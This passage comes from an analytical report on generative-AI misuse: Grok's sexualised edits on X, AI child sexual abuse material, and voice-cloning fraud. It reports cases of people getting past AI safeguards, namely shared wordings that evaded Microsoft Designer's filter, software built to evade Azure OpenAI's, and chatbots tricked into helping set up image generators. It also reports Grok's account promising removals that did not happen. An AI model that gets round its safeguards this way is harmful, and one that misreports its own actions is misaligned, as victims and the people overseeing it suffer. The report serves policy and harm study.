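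Visibility also affects later counts. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that researchers linked most of the attacks to Grok, but a picture posted by Grok's own account is far easier to trace than one from an anonymous app.

### Why people didn't need an open model

Nudify apps had been selling the same edit for years, so this kind of misuse did not begin with a frontier service, even though the Grok case involved a leading company. Nothing suggests that users chose Grok because its image model was the best available.

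Using Grok this way was free until 9 January and took no skill. People have to seek out an open model or a nudify app, and the apps usually charge, whereas an X user could type a short instruction under a photograph already on the screen. Many of the X users who did this had probably never looked for a deepfake tool.

X also gave the fakes an audience. Someone who makes a fake on a home computer still has to publish it, but Grok's reply appeared where the woman and her followers would see it, which suited users who wanted to humiliate her. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, told Bloomberg that the tool was free and tied to a built-in distribution system.

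All of this mattered only because the safeguards were weak. Grok usually refused requests for full nudity on X but complied with requests for revealing clothes. AI Forensics stressed that users did not need to trick it, since plain requests worked. ChatGPT refused when Bloomberg asked it for a similar edit. It was also easy to use and had a vast number of users, so ease of use alone cannot explain why the mass misuse happened on X.

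Events after the restrictions support this. xAI kept the service running but changed which requests it would accept, and within about two weeks the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from half to under a tenth. Because xAI hosted the service, it could have made this change earlier.

Hosting Grok also let X see which accounts made the requests. This did not deter these users, who made their requests in public, but some offenders against children avoid Grok because X can see what their accounts request.

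### xAI's response and its safety staff

Musk first responded by putting the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported this statement alongside the centre's findings. The denial covers only naked images, so it does not rule out sexualised pictures of children in bikinis.

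Some news reports, including *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), quoted a post from Grok's account that appeared to admit "lapses in safeguards" and said "we" were urgently fixing them. A chatbot writes the account's posts, so they are weak evidence of what xAI's managers knew or were doing. Grok also told women who complained that it would remove their pictures, but in many cases the pictures stayed up. X itself later declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the centre's sample were still public.

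Vergnolle relays a Washington Post report, based on internal documents it obtained, that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Even a team that small could have found the failure by typing the requests that users typed. Its size doesn't prove that xAI ignored warnings, and engineers elsewhere in the company may have worked on filters.

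The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits it to identifying risks including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

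In the United States, several women are suing xAI over images of themselves as children. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* that a fourth plaintiff had joined the suit. The new plaintiff alleges that someone used Grok to make abuse material from her childhood photographs. No court has yet tested the women's claims.

### Two earlier failures at Microsoft

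Grok was not the first hosted service from a major company to produce sexual deepfakes. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft Designer, a free image tool built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Designer blocked obvious requests, but the group shared wordings that got past the block. Microsoft closed the loopholes within days. DALL-E 3 was among the best image generators of its time, which makes this a clearer example of frontier misuse than Grok. However, the incident was much smaller, and the evidence linking the images to Designer is mainly what the group's members wrote.

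In the second case, an international network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' exposed login credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. According to a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024, members built software to get around the safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft seized a website central to the operation and in February 2025 named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

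People therefore went to some trouble to misuse well-guarded services even though open image models were free, presumably because the hosted models were better or easier to use. Misusing Azure also required organised theft and custom software, and Microsoft could trace the accounts afterwards.

### The regulators' cases and the EU ban

Nearly a year after the surge, neither of the two main European investigations has reached a decision. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to shield children from pornography after X changed its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds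 to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the UK's Information Commissioner is also investigating.

In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission had not reached a decision in its Digital Services Act investigation by 3 December. X is contesting a €120 million fine in court with the US government's support, but that fine comes from an older case about blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own app and website, where the more explicit material was.

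A newer law closes some of that gap. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, whether or not a social network is attached. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), developers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they offer a system in the EU. The ban can therefore reach a general chatbot as well as a nudify app. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

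The ban covers realistic depictions, made without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. Many of January's bikini pictures might fall outside that wording. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. In tests of ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person, none refused the photograph because of its content, and six returned a nude for free. At least two sent the photograph to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which is rare direct evidence of which models such sites use. One morning is too early to judge enforcement, but many sites rely on a checkbox in which the user confirms consent, and a regulator cannot lawfully upload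 a real person's photograph without permission to see what happens to it. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to the sites' processing or creating a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

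## Child sexual abuse material: why offenders prefer models they run themselves

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a child risks prison, while in many places people who made them of adults have risked little more than a closed account. Those who target children therefore have a much stronger reason to care who can see their requests. Grok's users made their requests in public, but organised offenders who make child sexual abuse material with generative AI (AI CSAM) go to some trouble to hide theirs. This affects which tools they choose and how much outsiders can learn about them.

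### What the IWF counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material and get it removed. Its analysts follow up reports from the public and search the ordinary web and the dark web themselves, reaching the latter through anonymising software. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

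That is a rise of 26,385% in videos, but the total including still images grew by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 for the two years, so the missing 2024 figures can be found by subtraction.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 |
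| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 |

The number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. The IWF's analysts think some makers switched from stills to videos, although the charity doesn't track such switches. Stills have since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, a figure slightly lower than the one the charity first published.

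These totals depend heavily on where the analysts look and what the public sends them, as the IWF acknowledges. Reports in 2025 yielded an average of about 16 images or videos each, so a few large sources can change a year's figures. The Japan Times reported that the 1,286 videos the IWF found in the first half of 2025 came from 210 webpages. The 265-fold increase from 13 videos is good evidence that realistic AI video went from rare to common, but it doesn't show that offenders' production grew by the same factor.

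Analysts also miss some AI-generated material, because they record it as such only when its source or metadata indicates this. As the fakes improve, more of them are probably counted as ordinary photographs. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that recorded AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity acted on in 2025.

The AI videos were also more severe. Analysts put 65% of them in Category A, the most serious of three categories in UK sentencing guidelines, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. (Another IWF page gives 46% for apparently the same comparison.) Some of this gap may arise because much of the non-AI footage that the IWF sees was filmed by children whom offenders had tricked or pressured into recording themselves, and this footage is often less severe. But a generator also removes practical limits on what an offender can depict,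 and the IWF reports a growing preference for Category A material in forum discussions.

### What the forums recommend

The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders making AI CSAM. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models available on one dark web forum. Some generated likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others of child actors, influencers and young sports stars. In 2024, the charity described one offender who had shared models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe he is still active.

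Analysts also saw offenders advise each other against cloud services, including xAI's Grok Imagine, citing surveillance, data retention and the risk of being identified. Some forums ban members who try to use these services.

This evidence of motive is unusually direct because the users explained to each other why they chose their tools. For adult deepfakes, researchers mostly have to use downloads and detectors to infer why people chose a tool.

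The IWF's findings are weaker evidence of how much material comes from each kind of system. "Tool of choice" is the analysts' judgement, and the IWF publishes no breakdown by model. The count of 202 custom models doesn't show each system's share either, because people make such models mainly for open systems. Dark web forums also attract people who already worry about the police. Someone who types a request into a phone app may never visit these forums, so evidence from them would miss his habits.

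Hosted chatbots do play a supporting role. The IWF found forum users discussing how to get mainstream closed chatbots to help them set up open image generators without revealing their purpose. A company's chatbot can therefore contribute to the production of this material even if it refuses every request for an image. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The IWF says the open-source video generators that appeared in 2025 "may" have contributed to the increase in videos, and that they became popular with offenders immediately. It doesn't name the models, though the release of Alibaba's Wan fits the timing. Closed video generators were improving in the same months, so the timing alone can't show that open models caused the increase. But the forums' hostility to cloud services makes open models the more likely explanation.

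### Why privacy matters more than filters

US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them to police in the United States and abroad. If a user asks a hosted service for an illegal image, his account details and request may therefore reach the police. If he runs a model on his own computer, the police have to find him some other way, usually after he shares something.

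Offenders have two further reasons to run models privately. They can remove the filters that came with an open model and adapt the model to a particular child. No mainstream company would knowingly train its model on abuse images for a customer. People on the forums trade the images, the instructions and the finished LoRA add-ons, so taking down one copy does little about the others.

The IWF has described the effect on one survivor, whom it calls Olivia. An abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight, and the images circulated widely. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on those images and given the models away, so other people can make new abuse images of her.

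These offenders seem to care about hiding from companies at least as much as escaping their filters. Grok's filters were weak in January 2026, yet forum users mostly avoided it for fear of arrest. The IWF saw one offender share 16 images that he said came from Grok Imagine, but it could not verify his claim. Three of the images met the legal threshold for abuse material. If forum users typically avoid hosted services in this way, better filters on those services would do little to hinder the forums.

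Open models lag several months behind the best commercial ones, according to an estimate the IWF cites, and take more skill to set up. The IWF describes offenders with powerful hardware and workflows that took months to master. Both disadvantages are shrinking. Some newer models can imitate a particular child without custom training, which may eventually make the trade in custom models less important.

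Some governments are now targeting modified versions of open models. In February 2025 the UK government announced a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed to create child sexual abuse material. It also plans to let bodies such as the IWF test whether models can produce this material. The IWF has so far lacked the legal power to do so, which is partly why it knows more about what offenders say they use than about what particular services will produce.

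### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Offenders deliberately train custom models on abuse images. Developers of early open image generators may also have trained on some by accident, because they collected billions of pictures from the web and checked few of them.

In December 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published an investigation of LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images that was used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel took entries that an automated classifier had marked as probably unsafe and compared the images with databases of known abuse images. He then looked for similar images and had child protection specialists check the results. He identified 3,226 entries suspected of linking to abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them before publication.

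That is roughly one entry in 1.8 million, and likely an undercount, because known-image databases miss new material and many of the links were already dead.

It is less clear how much the abuse images affected the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but he did not claim they were the main reason a model could produce such material. A model that has learned about children from innocent photographs and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Removing only the illegal images would not solve that problem, so Thiel recommended keeping pictures of children out of the training data of any model that also learns from pornography.

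LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 it released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed. That month the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and many people had copies.

### A million reports about training data

Developers now have good reason to check their data, and one company's checks have badly distorted the figures for AI CSAM. NCMEC's CyberTipline receives reports mostly from technology companies. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

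About three-quarters of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with anyone using an AI model.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a text prompt to try to generate AI CSAM | 30,000 |
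| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |

(The rows come to about 1.43 million. NCMEC gives most of its figures as "more than" a round number, which may account for the rest.)

For months the public had no such breakdown. In July 2025 the New York Times put the number of AI-related reports in the first half of that year at 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published in January 2026 after a Bloomberg investigation, explains that Amazon's reports came from automated scans of training data. The scans compared the digital fingerprints of Amazon's files with those of known abuse images, and Amazon told Bloomberg that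 none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The CyberTipline form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which did not show how AI was involved.

Many of the matches were probably not abuse images. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC complained that it could not act on the reports. Amazon replied in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

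Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM and that the volume of reports about it was very low. Fuller figures that NCMEC published two months later suggest that this conclusion was too strong. Excluding Amazon's, there were about 400,000 reports in 2025. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them carried the AI label, other sources filed about 36,000 reports with that label that year, and their total rose about elevenfold in 2025.

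The figure of 400,000 reports for 2025, which circulated in November, has a related weakness. It includes 133,000 reports in which the role of AI is unknown, though it evidently leaves out Amazon's 1.1 million. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covered the study behind the figure, in which Childlight, a child safety institute, compared it with 4,700 reports in 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) adds that a report is a tip and doesn't represent a separate victim or image.

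### What users bring to hosted services

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports that involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. Most presumably came from companies that run AI services or platforms, since companies file nearly all CyberTipline reports. Clearly, not all offenders share the distrust of cloud services expressed on the forums.

The number of reports doesn't measure how many images those users obtained. About 80% of the 182,000 reports concern people who used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without typing a prompt. NCMEC's description doesn't make clear what the tool then did, and a report counts the same whether the service blocked the upload or complied. Only about 7,000 reports fall under generating or possessing the material.

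Report counts also rise when companies look harder for abuse material. OpenAI filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, which MediaPost, citing Wired, puts at about 80 times as many as a year earlier. More users, wider use of picture uploads and better detection would all raise that number, and it doesn't measure how much abuse material OpenAI's models produced. A model on a home computer generates no reports, so these figures can't show which kind of system offenders use more.

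CyberTipline reports contain little information about the models used to make finished images. By the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff had labelled more than 158,000 files in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the files had labelled about 11,000. Most companies were apparently not noting that a file was synthetic, let alone which model had made it.

The forum users may also overestimate how well some services can expose them. NCMEC lists companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. Its list for 2025 included xAI, Amazon's AI division and the chatbot company Character Technologies. NCMEC saw significant improvements in reports from xAI and Amazon early in 2026.

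### Two cases that name the software

Court cases are few and slow, but police who seize a computer can often see what was on it. In 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He sold some and gave others away. The IWF quotes a detective on the case as saying that Nelson used Daz 3D, a program for designing three-dimensional figures, with a built-in AI function.

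Daz 3D is commercial desktop software with many legitimate uses. It is an older way of making synthetic people, and is neither a leading image generator nor an open-weight model in the usual sense. Nelson's case suggests that at least some offenders could do serious harm without the newest models.

The American case fits the IWF's account better. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of young children and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the US constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed. Under that reasoning, an offender who runs a model privately and shares nothing would gain some legal as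 well as practical protection in the United States. The legal protection would not extend to images of identifiable real children, which other federal laws cover.

Both investigations began with the men's dealings with other people online, not with the image software. Nelson discussed his work with an undercover officer in a chatroom, and Instagram reported Anderegg's account to NCMEC. An offender who never dealt with others online would be much harder to find.

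### Customers and classmates

The forum regulars are a skilled minority, and other people get the same kind of material with much less effort. In 2025 the IWF found subscription sites that let customers generate images from a menu of child models, some of them clearly based on known victims. It also found companion chatbots posing as children, with abuse images on the same pages. Members of the public had found some of these services through advertisements on mainstream social media. The services are hosted, but their owners sell what a mainstream company would forbid. The IWF could not test whether the chatbots had produced the images, and it doesn't identify the models the sites run.

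Pupils mostly use nudify apps. In a Spanish case in 2023, twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified eleven boys who had made or shared the pictures. In 2024, fake sexual images spread through more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers. In a British survey, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their own age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

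Little of this is likely to reach the IWF's totals. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF and two partners estimated that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The IWF's 8,029 images and videos are evidently a small part of the whole, and its work on the dark web probably means that its sample overrepresents committed offenders.

British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software, and a child often can't know which tool a classmate or blackmailer used.

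Pupils who use nudify apps don't choose the model the app runs and probably couldn't install it themselves. They want something quick and cheap, and seldom think about server logs. Blocking the apps' payments and advertising, or adding filters to the hosted tools pupils already have, could therefore stop much of pupils' misuse while barely affecting the forums.

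## Voice-cloning fraud: cheap commercial services and free tools

After a phone call with a fake voice, police often have only the victim's memory of how it sounded, whereas they usually have a copy of a fake picture they are investigating. Without a recording, it is hard to find out which program a fraudster used, and sometimes whether the fraudster used one at all.

### How a program copies a voice

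The deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu describes two main kinds of voice-cloning system in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024). Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech. Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like someone else's while keeping the emotion and breathing of the original.

Commercial services and free tools both learn from recordings of many speakers how speech sounds in general and how voices differ. To copy a new voice, the system needs a sample of it. It typically converts the sample into numbers that capture features such as pitch, tone and accent, then generates speech that fits those numbers and the requested words. The sample can be short because it only has to show how this speaker differs from others.

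Adobe's voice-cloning program VoCo, demonstrated in 2016, needed about 20 minutes of speech. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs asked for a clean recording of just over a minute, according to Vice. By March 2025 a few seconds could be enough, Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* reported. Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published enough audio. Google researchers could already make a rough copy from about five seconds in 2018, though, and much of the later progress was in how convincing the copy sounded.

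### A suspected fraud, two cautious companies and a start-up

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to an account in Hungary, believing that his boss at the German parent company had ordered the transfer by phone. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, and people still cite it as the first voice-cloning fraud.

The evidence that AI was involved is thin. The victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed the callers had used software. But the public account includes no recording, forensic analysis or named program. Voice cloning existed by then, but a good mimic could also have made the call.

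In early January 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. They released some examples but not the model, and warned that people could use such a system for impersonation.

Less than three weeks later, anyone could clone a voice online. ElevenLabs opened a public test version of its service on 23 January, the same day it announced $2 million in funding, according to Harrison Dupré in *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. That is very little money for an AI company, and a sign that a good voice model needs little training compute.

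The following Sunday, 4chan users posted clips of celebrities' voices saying things the celebrities had never said. In one, the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Vice found a link to ElevenLabs' service in a post with a large set of these clips, which suggested but did not prove that they were made with it. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that many posts mentioned the company and that some users claimed it had banned them. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" but did not confirm that any particular clip came from its service. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) describes similar fakes of Hillary Clinton and Bill Gates on social media.

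ElevenLabs said publicly that it could trace any clip to the user who made it, and that it was considering identity checks or a manual review of every cloning request. By 1 February it had announced milder measures, which Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) lists as an end to voice cloning for free users, a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, and bans for accounts reported for harmful content.

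OpenAI moved much more slowly with its own system, Voice Engine. According to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company used it from September 2023 for ChatGPT's spoken replies and from November for a developer service with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. OpenAI previewed custom voices in March 2024 but did not open them to the public. It still lets only eligible customers create a voice from a recording, and they must supply a second recording in which the speaker consents.

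Microsoft and OpenAI kept fraudsters from using their voice-cloning systems, but a much smaller company was already selling voice cloning to the public. The two larger companies' caution may still have limited the harm, because a free voice cloner inside ChatGPT would have reached far more people than a start-up's test page did.

### The Biden robocall

The best-documented misuse of a cloned voice was political rather than financial. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged Democrats to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, counts 9,581 calls. It finds that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, hired a calling company and had the calls display the number of a local Democrat who was campaigning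 for Biden.

Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, made the audio. He told NBC News that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, and that he received $150 (*A magician says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024). He said he had believed that the people whose voices he imitated had authorised the work.

Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, had identified the tool before Carpenter came forward. Its chief executive explains the method in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024). Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second recording and analysed the speech in quarter-second segments. Speech generators leave faint regularities in their output, so the company compared those in the call with samples from 122 systems. It estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using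 similar components".

Other detectors did much worse. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*, ran both the phone recording of the call and Pindrop's cleaned version through ElevenLabs' own classifier. Tuquero tried four free tools on the phone recording in March.

| Detector | Recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' classifier | Phone call | 2% likely to come from ElevenLabs |
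| ElevenLabs' classifier | Pindrop's cleaned version | 84% likely to come from ElevenLabs |
| AI or Not | Phone call | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT's classifier | Phone call | Error message |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | Phone call | 69.7% likely to be AI-generated |

Phone lines and file compression remove some of the detail that detectors rely on, so the recordings investigators are most likely to have in a fraud case are among the hardest to analyse. V.S. Subrahmanian, a Northwestern University computer scientist whose group had tested 14 free or off-the-shelf detectors, told Tuquero that he could not recommend any of them.

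The identification of ElevenLabs is still well supported, because it doesn't depend on software alone. Carpenter named the service, supplied what he said was the original file, and showed reporters that the company had closed his account. The FCC's order also names ElevenLabs, but it cites Pindrop and NBC News for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

ElevenLabs' safeguards took effect only after the misuse had occurred. The company had begun requiring payment for voice cloning a year earlier, but Carpenter paid. Murphy and colleagues report that the company suspended the account once it had traced the audio to its creator, but the primary was already over. The company had about 40 employees, five of whom handled content moderation.

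The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, although he had admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

### What six companies asked for

After the robocall, ElevenLabs said it would block clones of candidates in the American and British elections. Ordinary people got less protection. In March 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of popular products from six companies. It found that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

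Of the six services tested, four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reports. Resemble AI asked for a recording made in real time, but the testers easily got around this. Descript had the best check. It required a specific spoken statement of consent, which is hard to fake without another cloning service.

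Claburn reports that even Descript asked new users for just a name and an email address, as did Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT. Four of the six companies charged nothing for a custom voice, according to Axios. An investigator who traced a clip to one of these accounts might find only an invented name.

Consumer Reports tested what the services would allow, not how many fraudsters use them. But like xAI with Grok, these companies had control that they did not use. They could have required proof of consent, as OpenAI does, instead of a tick-box, which is no harder for a fraudster to get past than a clause in an open model's licence.

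### Models anyone can download

Better checks at those companies would not affect people who run a cloning model themselves. In 2019 a student published a free program that made rough copies of a voice from a few seconds of speech. A hobbyist's model called Tortoise produced much better copies in 2022, before ElevenLabs opened to the public. In 2023 a start-up called Coqui released XTTS, which works from a clip of about six seconds. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was closing, but its model stayed online.

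Two later releases show that companies are hard to sort into careful and careless ones. Resemble AI, one of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test, published an open model called Chatterbox in 2025. It marks its output with an inaudible watermark, but users can remove that step because the code is public. Microsoft, which had not released VALL-E, published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. The company took the code down within weeks after finding that people were using it in unintended ways, but others already had copies.

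Fraudsters can therefore use either commercial services or free tools, and there is little evidence about which they choose. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, reported that criminals were already abusing voice cloning and that it could defeat security systems that recognise customers by voice. It also warned that "open-source or 'freemium' AI platforms" help inexperienced criminals. A freemium service gives away a basic version and charges for more, so the warning covers hosted services as well as open models.

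A cheap hosted service may suit fraudsters as well as an open model, because they risk less by using hosted services than offenders against children do. The company may never learn what a customer did with thirty seconds of ordinary-sounding speech, and criminals who deal in stolen card details can use them to pay for the service.

Cui and colleagues estimated which models had produced thousands of sexual deepfake images from one forum. There seems to be no comparable count for fake audio from real frauds, and the few identifications that exist may be skewed. Lyu told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' classifier is one of the first he tries, because so many people use the company's software. The classifier can only recognise ElevenLabs' own output, so if investigators have a good test for its voices and poor tests for those made with other tools, ElevenLabs will appear in more than its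 share of solved cases.

### What the FBI's $893 million covers

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is based on complaints that the public and businesses sent to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It classifies 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These complaints were about 2% of the year's total, and their losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost overall.

The FBI labelled these 22,364 complaints "AI Related" because the information in them refers to artificial intelligence, not because it established that a criminal used AI. The count could be too high, since it would include a victim who lost money to a fake investment scheme that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudsters had used no AI. It could also be too low, since it misses victims who never realised that AI was involved, and the FBI says there are many of them.

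| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 632.0 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 30.3 |
| Technical or customer support fraud | 574 | 19.5 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 19.0 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 18.8 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 12.6 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 7.1 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.9 |
| All other listed types | 3,886 | 56.4 |
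| Missing from the breakdown | 8,868 | 94.8 |

The last row is the difference between the FBI's totals and the sum of its breakdown, which leaves out about 40% of the complaints and 11% of the losses. The report doesn't explain the gap.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes fraudsters using AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and to make fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives endorsing a scheme. It doesn't separate losses due to cloned voices from those due to written chat.

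The FBI links only just over $5 million in losses specifically to voice cloning, all from "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related losses, and the figure is uncertain because the FBI's wording doesn't make clear whether all of those victims reported a cloned voice. Criminals also use cloned voices in business email compromise, posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. If cloned voices had been involved in all AI-related losses from business email compromise and from confidence and romance fraud, which includes distress scams, the total would be about $49 million. Celebrity voices in investment fraud would add to that total, but these data are not enough to calculate how much.

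Fraudsters were making fake distress calls long before they could clone voices, and a bad line, a sobbing caller and a frightened parent were often enough for the scam to work. Axios recounts the case of Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer who nearly wired money after hearing what he took to be his son's voice, in tears, describing a car accident. He told a Senate panel about it in 2023 as an example of voice cloning. As in the British case from 2019, the victim's recognition of a voice cannot show what produced it. The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 845,000 reports of impostor scams in 2024 but has no specific data on how many involved cloned voices.

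The FBI's published figures don't include which tool a criminal used, and victims could seldom say. The public also still doesn't know what software criminals used in a larger case from early 2024, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

ElevenLabs was among the best public voice cloners when people began abusing it, so they did not have to wait for a cheap imitation. But it was a small specialist company whose product cost almost nothing, and a rule aimed at the few richest AI developers would have missed it. These conclusions are based on the celebrity clips and the robocall, which people made to reach as many listeners as possible. Fraudsters who call one family at a time may well use something else.

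## Criminal chatbots: what WormGPT and its successors were built on

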